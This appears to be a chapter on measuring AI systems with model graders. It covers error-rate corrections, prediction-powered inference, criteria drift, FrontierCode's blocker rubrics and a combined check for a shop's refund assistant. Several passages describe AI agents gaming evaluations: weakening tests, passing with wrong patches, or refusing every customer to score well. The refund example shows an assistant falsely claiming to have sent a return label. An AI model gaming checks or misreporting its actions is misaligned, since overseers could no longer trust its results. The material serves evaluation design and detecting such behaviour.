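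Using a model to supply missing human labels defeats the purpose of comparing a grader with human experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

The developers should tune the grading prompt on some of the labels and measure its errors on others they haven't looked at. Whenever they read a disagreement and reword the prompt to fix it, the prompt fits those replies better, even if it gets no better on others. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal adjustments of this kind as cheating if the developers then measure the grader on the same replies. If disappointing error rates lead the developers to revise the prompt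 again, they need fresh labels for the next measurement.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it rejects. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75 rejects 5% of good outputs and accepts 25% of bad ones.

Raw agreement combines the two rates, so when most outputs are good, a grader that passes everything scores high, as it would on HealthBench and RuVerBench. If 900 of 1,000 replies are good, such a grader agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time but catches none of the bad replies. The grader that passes 95% of good replies and catches 75% of bad ones agrees 93% of the time, only three points more.

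The same problem occurs in real results. In one chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of answers correctly 81% of the time. It recognized 70% of the answers that were too short, but only 14% of those that were too long.

A grader that agrees with the truth on most outputs can still report a misleading score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader agrees with the truth on a share r of outputs, the pass rate it reports can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. With 95% agreement, one system's score could be five percentage points too high and another's five points too low, so without further information, only a true gap of more than ten points guarantees the right order. To guarantee the right order for two systems that differ by two points, the grader would need more than 99% agreement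 on each.

### Correcting the pass rate

The grader passes most of the good outputs and some of the bad ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

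If the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75 passes 60% of the shop's replies, the true share of good replies is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 50%. As a check, if 500 of 1,000 replies are good, the grader passes 475 good ones and 125 bad ones, for a total of 600, or 60%.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows how to report the uncertainty in the result.

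With this grader, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 83% and too low when it is above that. If 95% of the replies were good, the grader would pass only 91.5%, because its false rejections would outnumber its false acceptances.

The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then passes good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts contain no information. The formula can also give impossible results, such as a true rate of −7% if the same grader passed only 20% of the replies. Lee and colleagues replace negative results with zero, but a result far below zero suggests that the measured error rates don't apply to these outputs.

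### How a ranking can reverse

The grader's error rates can differ between the systems it grades. In the table, system B is worse than system A, but the grader catches fewer of system B's errors because they are more fluent.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Good outputs passed, as a share of all outputs | 47.5% | 42.75% |
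| Bad outputs passed, as a share of all outputs | 5% | 16.5% |
| **Observed pass rate** | **52.5%** | **59.25%** |

B appears almost seven points better than A when it is actually five points worse. Correcting each system's score with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on that system recovers the true rates of 50% for A and 45% for B. But if the shop measured the grader only on A and used that sensitivity and specificity for both systems, B's corrected rate would be about 58%, and its apparent lead would grow to eight points.

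Applying the same correction to both scores cannot fix a wrong ranking. The correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, which is less than 1 for any imperfect grader, so the higher score stays higher and the gap widens.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two graders ranked two models in the wrong order and a shared correction widened the error. The graders judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the graders' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. All four confidence intervals excluded zero, so each result was statistically significant in the wrong direction.

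Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. A score of 0 means the grades carry no information, and 1 is perfect. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each system, along with the difference between systems. A large difference is a reason not to use the same correction for both, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On math questions, the two models were practically tied and the graders' error rates did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

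A ranking can also reverse when the grader is weaker than the systems it grades. Suppose a grader marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. System C gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and system D gets the 80 right plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the grader gets wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. C therefore scores 95 and D scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues proved that this complete reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every system correctly answers all the questions that the grader does.

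In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It answered 79% of the questions correctly but still ranked the models badly out of order. These models are old, and a grader given the correct answers would not make this mistake.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The shop's corrected rate of 50% depends on a sensitivity and specificity that it estimated from a limited number of labels. Let p be the observed rate, t the corrected rate and n the number of outputs the model graded. Let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of good and bad outputs that people labeled. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

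variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The first term is the usual uncertainty from grading a sample of outputs. The second and third come from not knowing the grader's error rates exactly. Dividing by the square of a number below 1 makes all three larger, and a poor grader can make the interval too wide to be useful.

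Suppose the shop graded 1,000 replies and labeled another 200, 100 good and 100 bad. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or 8 points, in each direction, so the true rate is probably between 42% and 58%. An ordinary interval around the raw score would run from 57% to 63%, which is narrower but excludes the true rate.

Lee and colleagues use a slightly adjusted version of this formula that works better with small samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval almost never did, except at a few values where the grader's two kinds of error canceled out.

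Having the model grade more replies helps only a little. Unlimited verdicts would shrink the shop's margin of error from 8 points to 6.8, and getting it down to 5 would take about 370 labels. The shop can also divide its labels better between good and bad replies. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample, then collecting more labels of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In this example, the shop would label about three bad replies for every two good ones.

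A simpler alternative is to ignore the grader and report the share of good replies in a random sample labeled by people. With 200 labels and a true rate of 50%, the margin of error is 6.9 points, smaller than the 8 points from the correction formula with 1,000 graded replies. If half the outputs are good and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than human labels alone.

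Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far the grader's average is from the human average on the labeled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on all the others:

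estimated true rate = grader's pass rate on the unlabeled outputs − (grader's pass rate − human pass rate on the labeled outputs)

Suppose the grader passes 60% of 10,000 replies. People label another 200, chosen at random, and pass 100 of them, while the grader passes 122. The grader's pass rate is 11 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 60% − 11% = 49%. The human labels alone would give 50%. The corrected estimate is slightly lower because the grader passed 61% of the labeled replies and 60% of the other 10,000, which suggests that the labeled sample was slightly better than average.

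The method works because the grader and the labelers score the same replies. If a sample contains unusually many good ones, both averages rise, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference between them. A later version, PPI++, also weights the grader's contribution by how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on the human labels.

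Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples when the labeled outputs are chosen at random. In the shop's example, PPI++ has a margin of about 5 points, compared with about 7 for either the formula or the human labels alone.

Another way to express the gain is as the number of extra labels it is worth:

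effective labels = labels ÷ [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/total outputs)]

ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. The shop's grader has a ρ² of about 0.51, so its 200 human labels are as informative as about 400 would be without the grader. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and makes each label as informative as about one and a half. Below 0.2, he advises using the human labels alone. He also recommends at least 30 labels for each system or condition compared, and his software does not allow the method with fewer than 15.

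#### Correction despite high agreement

Many researchers check that a grader agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference, where a standard test should find a difference only 5% of the time. In one case with pass-or-fail verdicts, the tests found a false difference about 37% of the time, even though the grader had a kappa of 0.81.

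On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This may be because even a small bias toward one system looks statistically significant when a grader's scores have little random noise.

#### When the outputs change

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the outputs being measured, while the Rogan–Gladen formula needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Suppose the shop improves its assistant and the true pass rate rises from 50% to 80%. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the grader will pass 81% of replies. Subtracting the old average error of 10 points would give 71%, while the formula gives the correct 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

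But the errors that remain after an improvement may be harder to spot. If specificity fell from 0.75 to 0.50, the grader would pass 86% of the replies, and the formula would give 87% with the old values. The safest option is to label a new random sample after each major change.

The same applies to comparisons between systems. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model was the only method that put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Newer work tries to use labels more efficiently. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results determine which pair of models people compare next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the pass rate and accounts for the grader's error rates in a single step, and it can let the error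 rates vary between types of output.

### At most twice the data

In "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", Dorner and colleagues found that a grader can at most halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate the strongest models, even with the best possible correction.

The theorem covers pass-or-fail scores. People label a random sample of outputs, the grader judges those and any number of others, and the goal is to estimate the system's true pass rate without bias. The correction may use only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the questions. Under these conditions, no method has lower variance than an optimally weighted version of prediction-powered inference. Even with unlimited verdicts, the grader can reduce the number of labels needed for a given precision by at most a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²).

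The other assumption is that the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is then at most 0.5, so the grader can make one label worth at most two.

For example, suppose a system gets 92% of its tasks right and the grader's verdicts are 90% accurate. In 100 outputs, the system makes 8 errors and the grader makes 10. If the grader accepts 93% of good outputs (its sensitivity) and rejects about 56% of bad ones (its specificity), ρ² is only 0.18, and 200 labels combined with the grader's verdicts are worth about 243 labels alone. To come close to doubling the value of the labels, the grader would have to catch all 8 bad outputs and wrongly reject only about 8 good ones.

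This matters most for the strongest models, because the available graders are often no better than the models they grade. A company that needs 1,000 expert labels to measure such a model precisely would still need at least 500, no matter how many grader verdicts it adds or which correction formula it uses.

A grader can do better if judging is easier than doing the task. The shop's grader can be more accurate than the assistant because it has the return policy and the order record. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four. Many companies use weaker systems to save money, and these are also easier to grade.

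In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, using a model as the grader could cut the number of labels needed on MMLU by more than half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was often much smaller. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped, but the reduction was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Labeling different types of question separately also rarely cut the number by more than half.

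The theorem is about measuring an average, so a grader that saves few labels can still help find individual replies that a person should check.

### When the gold labels change

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. But even one person's standards can change during labeling.

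Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and then picks the code checks or model graders that best match the user's own grades. The practitioners judged a model's lists of the people, companies and other entities mentioned in tweets.

Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

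Participants also meant different things by the same criterion. All of them had a rule against hashtags in the lists, but one wanted the model to leave out "Nike" altogether if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the second participant's grades.

The study was small and used one task, but it shows a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs and discover those criteria by grading. The shop's returns manager might first pass any reply with the right decision, then read "I'm sorry, but we never accept opened items" and decide that the reason has to be right too. Her earlier and later labels would then follow different rules. A grader that applies the new rule correctly would disagree with the old labels, and the shop would count those disagreements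 as the grader's errors.

She can reduce the problem by reading a first batch of replies until her criteria stop changing, then freezing the rubric before she labels a fresh sample for the measurement. If she changes a criterion later, she should relabel the earlier replies. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs can always raise new questions.

Experts can also disagree after the criteria are fixed. The two groups that labeled RuVerBench disagreed on almost 10% of the items, and the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Arawjo recommends using a model grader only where people would substantially agree with each other, and otherwise labeling everything by hand or with a trusted automatic measure.

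Even a few wrong labels can make a good grader look bad. Suppose a perfect grader judges 1,000 replies, of which 900 are good, and the human labels are wrong 5% of the time. The labelers mark 45 good replies as bad and 5 bad replies as good, so they label 140 replies bad in total. The grader fails only the 95 of those that are actually bad, so its measured specificity is 68% instead of 100%. Putting the measured rates into the formula changes the grader's correct pass rate of 90% to 86%, the share of replies that the labelers passed.

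## Which checks should be code, which a rubric, and how are they combined?

In January 2026, Anthropic advised developers to use deterministic graders where possible, model graders where necessary or where flexibility helps, and human graders sparingly, for validation. Deterministic graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, and when a check fails, a developer can usually see why. Model graders can handle nuance and free-form text, but they cost more, their results vary, and developers have to calibrate them against human graders. Human experts give the best judgments but are slow and expensive.

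In the headphones example, a database query can show whether the assistant recorded a refund, but a grader has to read the reply to judge whether it gives the right reason for refusing one.

### When a rigid test is the worse choice

Code can check something about almost any output, so "where possible" needs a limit. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" was fast, cheap and repeatable, but it gave the wrong result every time. Anthropic describes two more faulty checks. An audit of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. Some of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude lost points for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored higher.

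Neither case needs a model grader, because the developer can name the file path or correct the threshold. Developers can test a check by writing a good answer that fails it. If a small fix to the check lets that answer pass, code is still the better choice. If new good answers keep failing after each fix, as they would with a search for "14-day limit", the check should be a rubric criterion.

Anthropic illustrates a mixed check with an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed and the conversation took at most ten turns. It also checks that the agent called the tools for verifying the customer's identity, refunding up to $100 and sending a confirmation. A model grader judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

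The shop couldn't reuse this check for the opened headphones, since it would fail every correct reply for not processing a refund. The required tool calls also seem to conflict with Anthropic's advice to grade results over steps. The identity check is a reasonable exception, because skipping it would let a stranger claim the customer's refund, and the database can look the same either way. The ten-turn limit is harder to defend as a strict requirement, because a customer with many questions may need more.

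Anthropic describes three ways to combine graders: requiring all of them to pass, requiring their weighted scores to reach a threshold, or using a hybrid that makes some checks compulsory and weights the others.

### FrontierCode's six kinds of check

FrontierCode, which the coding-agent company Cognition released in June 2026, is a hybrid. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. An agent gets a short description of the change and the project's guidelines on testing and style. Its patch then goes through up to six kinds of check.

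| Check | What the patch has to do | Does a model take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | Pass test files that the benchmark adds to the project | No |
| Commands | Let commands such as the build and style checks finish without an error | No |
| The agent's tests on the old code | Include tests that fail on the code from before the fix | No |
| Scope | Stay within limits on which files and how many lines it changes | Sometimes, to judge where in a file a change belongs |
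| Adapted tests | Pass tests that a model has adjusted to the patch's names and wording | Yes, before the tests run |
| Quality criteria | Reach a threshold when a model grades it against written instructions | Yes |

The third check is needed because tests written by agents may pass whatever the code does. If a test passes on the old, broken code, it can't be detecting the bug. But failing on that code isn't enough to make a test good. A test that calls a new function will fail there because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing about what the function does.

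Adapted tests address the opposite problem, in which a test rejects good code over a detail. The pylint tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation". FrontierCode's tool, mutagent, uses a model to make edits and could change that name in the tests to the one the agent chose. It can instead edit the application code. The tests then run as ordinary code, but their result is reliable only if the model's edit is correct. A model that changes too much could remove the requirement the test was meant to check.

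#### A patch that works and scores zero

Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to write a function, LOG_WARNING(), and use it for every warning in the program. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

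Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING(), but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the file, and the rest would still go to the screen.

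This criterion is a blocker in the rubric. If it were worth two points out of ten and the patch met every other criterion, a weighted average would give the patch 80%, while FrontierCode gives it zero. Another maintainer might merge the patch and ask for a small follow-up, so the zero reflects this project's standards as much as the quality of the code.

Each model attempts every task five times at each level of reasoning effort, and the benchmark reports the model's average score at its best level. A model that scores 90% in two attempts and zero in the other three, because it failed a blocker, averages 36%.

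### How authors try to break their own rubrics

Before a FrontierCode task goes into use, its author writes what Lu and colleagues call a hack report. The author first tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. If that succeeds, the rubric has a gap. The author then writes a valid patch that differs from the reference solution, and the rubric is too rigid if this patch fails. Cognition also asks Devin, its coding agent, to look for new ways to cheat.

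Next, the author writes four solutions that should get different scores between 0% and 100%. If a mediocre solution scores nearly the same as an excellent one, the weights or criteria need revising. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and researchers solve a random sample of tasks themselves to check whether the instructions and grading are fair.

This process looks for both kinds of error, but it depends on what the author and Devin can think of.

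#### The 81% claim

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, where a false positive means accepting a wrong patch. Later in the same post, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, but they define those errors to include rejecting good patches.

Cutting false acceptances by 81% is different from cutting all errors by 81%. Suppose a benchmark wrongly accepts 20 patches and wrongly rejects 20. Cutting only the false acceptances by 81% would leave about 24 of the 40 errors, a reduction of 40%. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about eight. The post bases the result on an analysis of agents' attempts but doesn't explain who decided which patches were good. SWE-Bench Pro is also easy to beat on this measure, since OpenAI found many broken tasks in it.

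Cognition has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Devin and trains its own coding models, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes one of them with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The company keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

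### Version 2.0 and unstated requirements

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found rare cases that the original had missed. In one project, an automated audit found a security vulnerability in the merged code.

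The new version puts more weight on "thoroughness" criteria, which cover what an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the task describes a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

This is in tension with other advice on fairness. Anthropic recommends that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description, and OpenAI counted tests of unmentioned requirements as faults in its audits. Cognition answers that a real user wouldn't list every place a bug occurs but would still be annoyed to find it half fixed. The criteria are fair if the unstated requirement can be found in the code. A second copy of the same bug can be found there, but the name "get_annotation" couldn't be worked out from the code because it was one choice among many. The maintainer will have to judge cases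 in between.

Each added blocker also gives a model grader another chance to reject good work by mistake. Code checks don't add this random error, which is a good reason to prefer them for blockers.

Every model that Cognition lists scored lower on the new version, and some fell much further than others:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Points lost | Score on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
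| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth, which is some evidence that the company didn't design the new version to favor it. The drop may also mean that version 1.1 overstated how good SWE-2 was.

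Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score since then, at 49.1%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, takes this figure from Anthropic's launch comparison of November 9, which lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, which may explain part of the difference.

Fable's score of 49.1% is the minimum share of its patches that were fit to merge, meaning they cleared every blocker. This is because failed patches count as zero and no patch can score above 100%. The actual share is higher if any passing patches lost points on style.

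### Choosing a patch without running it

FrontierCode's maintainers spend a working week on each task, which is too slow for a developer who wants to check patches for new issues every day. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, Scale AI, January 2026) tested rubrics written by a model instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project's code, then wrote criteria weighted from one to three. These covered whether the patch changed only what it needed to, met the issue's requirements, avoided cheating such as weakening tests, and seemed likely to run correctly. GPT-5 then graded patches against the criteria by reading them, without running any code.

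Two small open models, both now old, each wrote 16 patches for every one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often the patch with the highest rubric score passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
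| GPT-5's direct judgment of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Sonnet 4.5 | **40.6%** | **54.2%** |
| The hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The last row is the best possible result, because none of the 16 patches passed on the remaining tasks. The rubric achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and the model-written tests achieved a little under 40%. The rubric beat the next best method by about four points. The standard error on the 54.2% is 2.2 points, so that lead would be modest evidence with one set of patches, but it appeared with both sets.

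The rubric beat tests written by a model, and tests written by human developers served as the answer key, so this result doesn't show that rubrics are better than tests in general. A model-written test has to run without errors and give different results for good and bad patches, while a rubric doesn't have to run. When Raghavendra and colleagues combined the rubric with the model-written tests, the combination did better than either alone.

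#### Where the rubric and the tests disagree

About 89% of the time, a patch that passed the hidden tests scored higher on the rubric than one that failed them (an ROC-AUC of 0.886). Most passing patches scored between 0.85 and 1, but some fell below 0.7. For 100 tasks, GPT-5 classified the criteria that these low-scoring patches had failed. It judged 54% of the rejections useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or a rare case. It judged the other 46% not useful, often because the criterion demanded one particular fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

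In one of the useful cases, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving certain figures because it hadn't supplied an object that draws them. The patch returned an empty box of zero size whenever that object was missing. This stopped the crash and the tests passed, but Matplotlib still didn't supply the object.

Rubrics were more specific when the model writing them could read the project's code. Without access, Sonnet 4.5 wrote criteria such as "targets code paths handling relational operators", which leaves the grader to decide which paths count. With access, it named the method to add and the class to add it to. Access improved the choice of patches by 4.0 points for one model and 1.4 for the other. But a criterion that specific also rejects a valid fix in a different place, much as the pylint test did. The human developers' own patches averaged 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and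 tended to lose points on criteria about where to make the change.

Clear criteria also made the grader more consistent. The researchers had GPT-5 grade 100 criteria written by Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B, five times each. At least one verdict differed for two of Sonnet's criteria and nine of Qwen's. These counts are small, so chance could explain some of the gap.

### A combined check for the headphones

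The shop can now build a check that would have caught the refund answer. Each trial starts from a clean copy of the shop's database, with the date fixed at day 20 and the order marked as opened. The first check compares the returns, refunds and credits with their starting state. If any of these have changed, the trial fails and the shop doesn't pay for a model grader.

The next check is for the promised label. A database query can count the labels created during the trial:

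```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM return_labels
WHERE order_id = 1042 AND created_at >= :trial_start;
```

The query returns zero for both the refund answer and a correct refusal, so it can't catch the false promise on its own. A model grader therefore lists every action the reply claims the assistant took, quotes the words and gives each claim a type, such as "label" or "email". Code then looks for a record matching each claim and fails the reply if any is missing. With a model grader, "your label is on its way" counts as a claim even though it doesn't contain "emailed". The query checks whether the label exists, so the model doesn't have to.

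The remaining checks form a rubric, with the same weights as before. The old penalty for promising a forbidden refund becomes a blocker.

| Check | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The returns, refunds and credits are unchanged | Code | Blocking |
| Every action the reply claims has a record | Model lists, code looks up | Blocking |
| Makes no promise of a refund or credit | Model with the policy | Blocking |
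| Says the 14-day limit for opened items has passed | Model | Blocking, 5 points |
| Says no refund or credit is due | Model | Blocking, 3 points |
| Cites the opened-item clause | Model | 2 points |
| Is courteous | Model | 1 point |

The next table compares the earlier weighted rubric with the combined check.

| Reply | Weighted rubric | Combined check |
|---|---|---|
| The refund answer | −64% | 0% |
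| The refusal with a goodwill refund | 27% | 0% |
| "I'm sorry, but we never accept opened items" | 36% | 0% |
| A perfect reply that also claims to have emailed a copy of the policy | 100% | 0% |
| A correct, courteous reply that doesn't cite the clause | 82% | 82% |
| A correct but curt reply that doesn't cite the clause | 73% | 73% |

Tone can now move a correct reply up or down by one point in 11, but it can't make a wrong one pass. However, the check gives the false reason and the refund promise the same score. Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that completes most of a task is better than one that fails immediately. The shop can use the blockers to decide whether a reply passes and keep the separate verdicts to see what went wrong.

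Before relying on the check, the shop should write its own hack report. It could include a deliberately bad reply such as "You've missed the deadline for opened items, so nothing is due, but I'll sort something out for you", which hints at a refund without naming one. It could also include an unusual but valid reply, such as "I'm afraid you're six days late, because anything unsealed has to come back within two weeks, so I can't offer you money or credit." This reply contains neither "14-day" nor "opened", and a grader that rejects it is applying the criterion too literally.

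The shop also needs tasks with other correct answers. A customer with an unopened box on day 20 should get a full refund, and one with an opened box on day 10 should get store credit. Otherwise, an assistant that politely refuses everyone, citing the same deadline, would get full marks. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude and had to test both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't. Anthropic also suggests writing, for each task, a reference answer that passes every grader, which shows that the task is possible and the graders work.

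### What runs on every change, and what it costs

Anthropic recommends running automated checks on every change to an agent and every model upgrade, reading a sample of transcripts each week, and keeping formal human studies for calibrating model graders or judging subjective work. The shop's version might look like this:

| When | What runs |
|---|---|
| Every change | All the checks on 20 tasks, three trials each |
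| Before a release or a change of model | All the checks on the same tasks, 60 trials each |
| Every week | The returns manager reads 30 random replies to real customers, including ones that passed |
| After a change to the grader or rubric | Two people label about 200 fresh replies |

The database checks cost almost nothing. For the model grader, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each of the six model-graded checks takes 1,500 input tokens and 150 output tokens, grading one reply costs about 2.7 cents. Grading the 60 replies after every change would cost about $1.60, and grading the 1,200 before a release about $32. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost four times as much, and a grader that reasons at length before each verdict would cost more than these estimates. Running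 the assistant is extra.

Running a coding agent usually costs far more than grading its output. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode 2.0 task at its high effort setting and $44.70 at its maximum setting. In the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, grading a patch cost $0.003 with a rubric and $0.001 with tests. Writing the rubric cost about 25 cents per task, and writing the tests cost about 50 cents. At those prices, tests become cheaper overall once a developer has graded about 127 patches for the same task, so they suit a check that runs on every change for months.

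The shop can let a failed database check stop a release automatically, but a person should read the replies that the model grader fails. If each of the grader's four blocking verdicts is 99% accurate and the errors are independent, the grader will wrongly fail about 4% of perfect replies, or two or three of the 60 after every change. An assistant that always answers correctly would then appear to pass ten trials in a row only about 67% of the time, so the shop also has to allow for the grader's errors when it calculates pass^k.

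The weekly sample takes the manager perhaps half an hour. Labeling 200 replies twice would take nearly seven hours at a minute each, so the shop does it only when the grader or the rubric changes. When the manager finds a bad reply that passed, she can turn the customer's question into a new task and add the reply to the examples the check has to reject.
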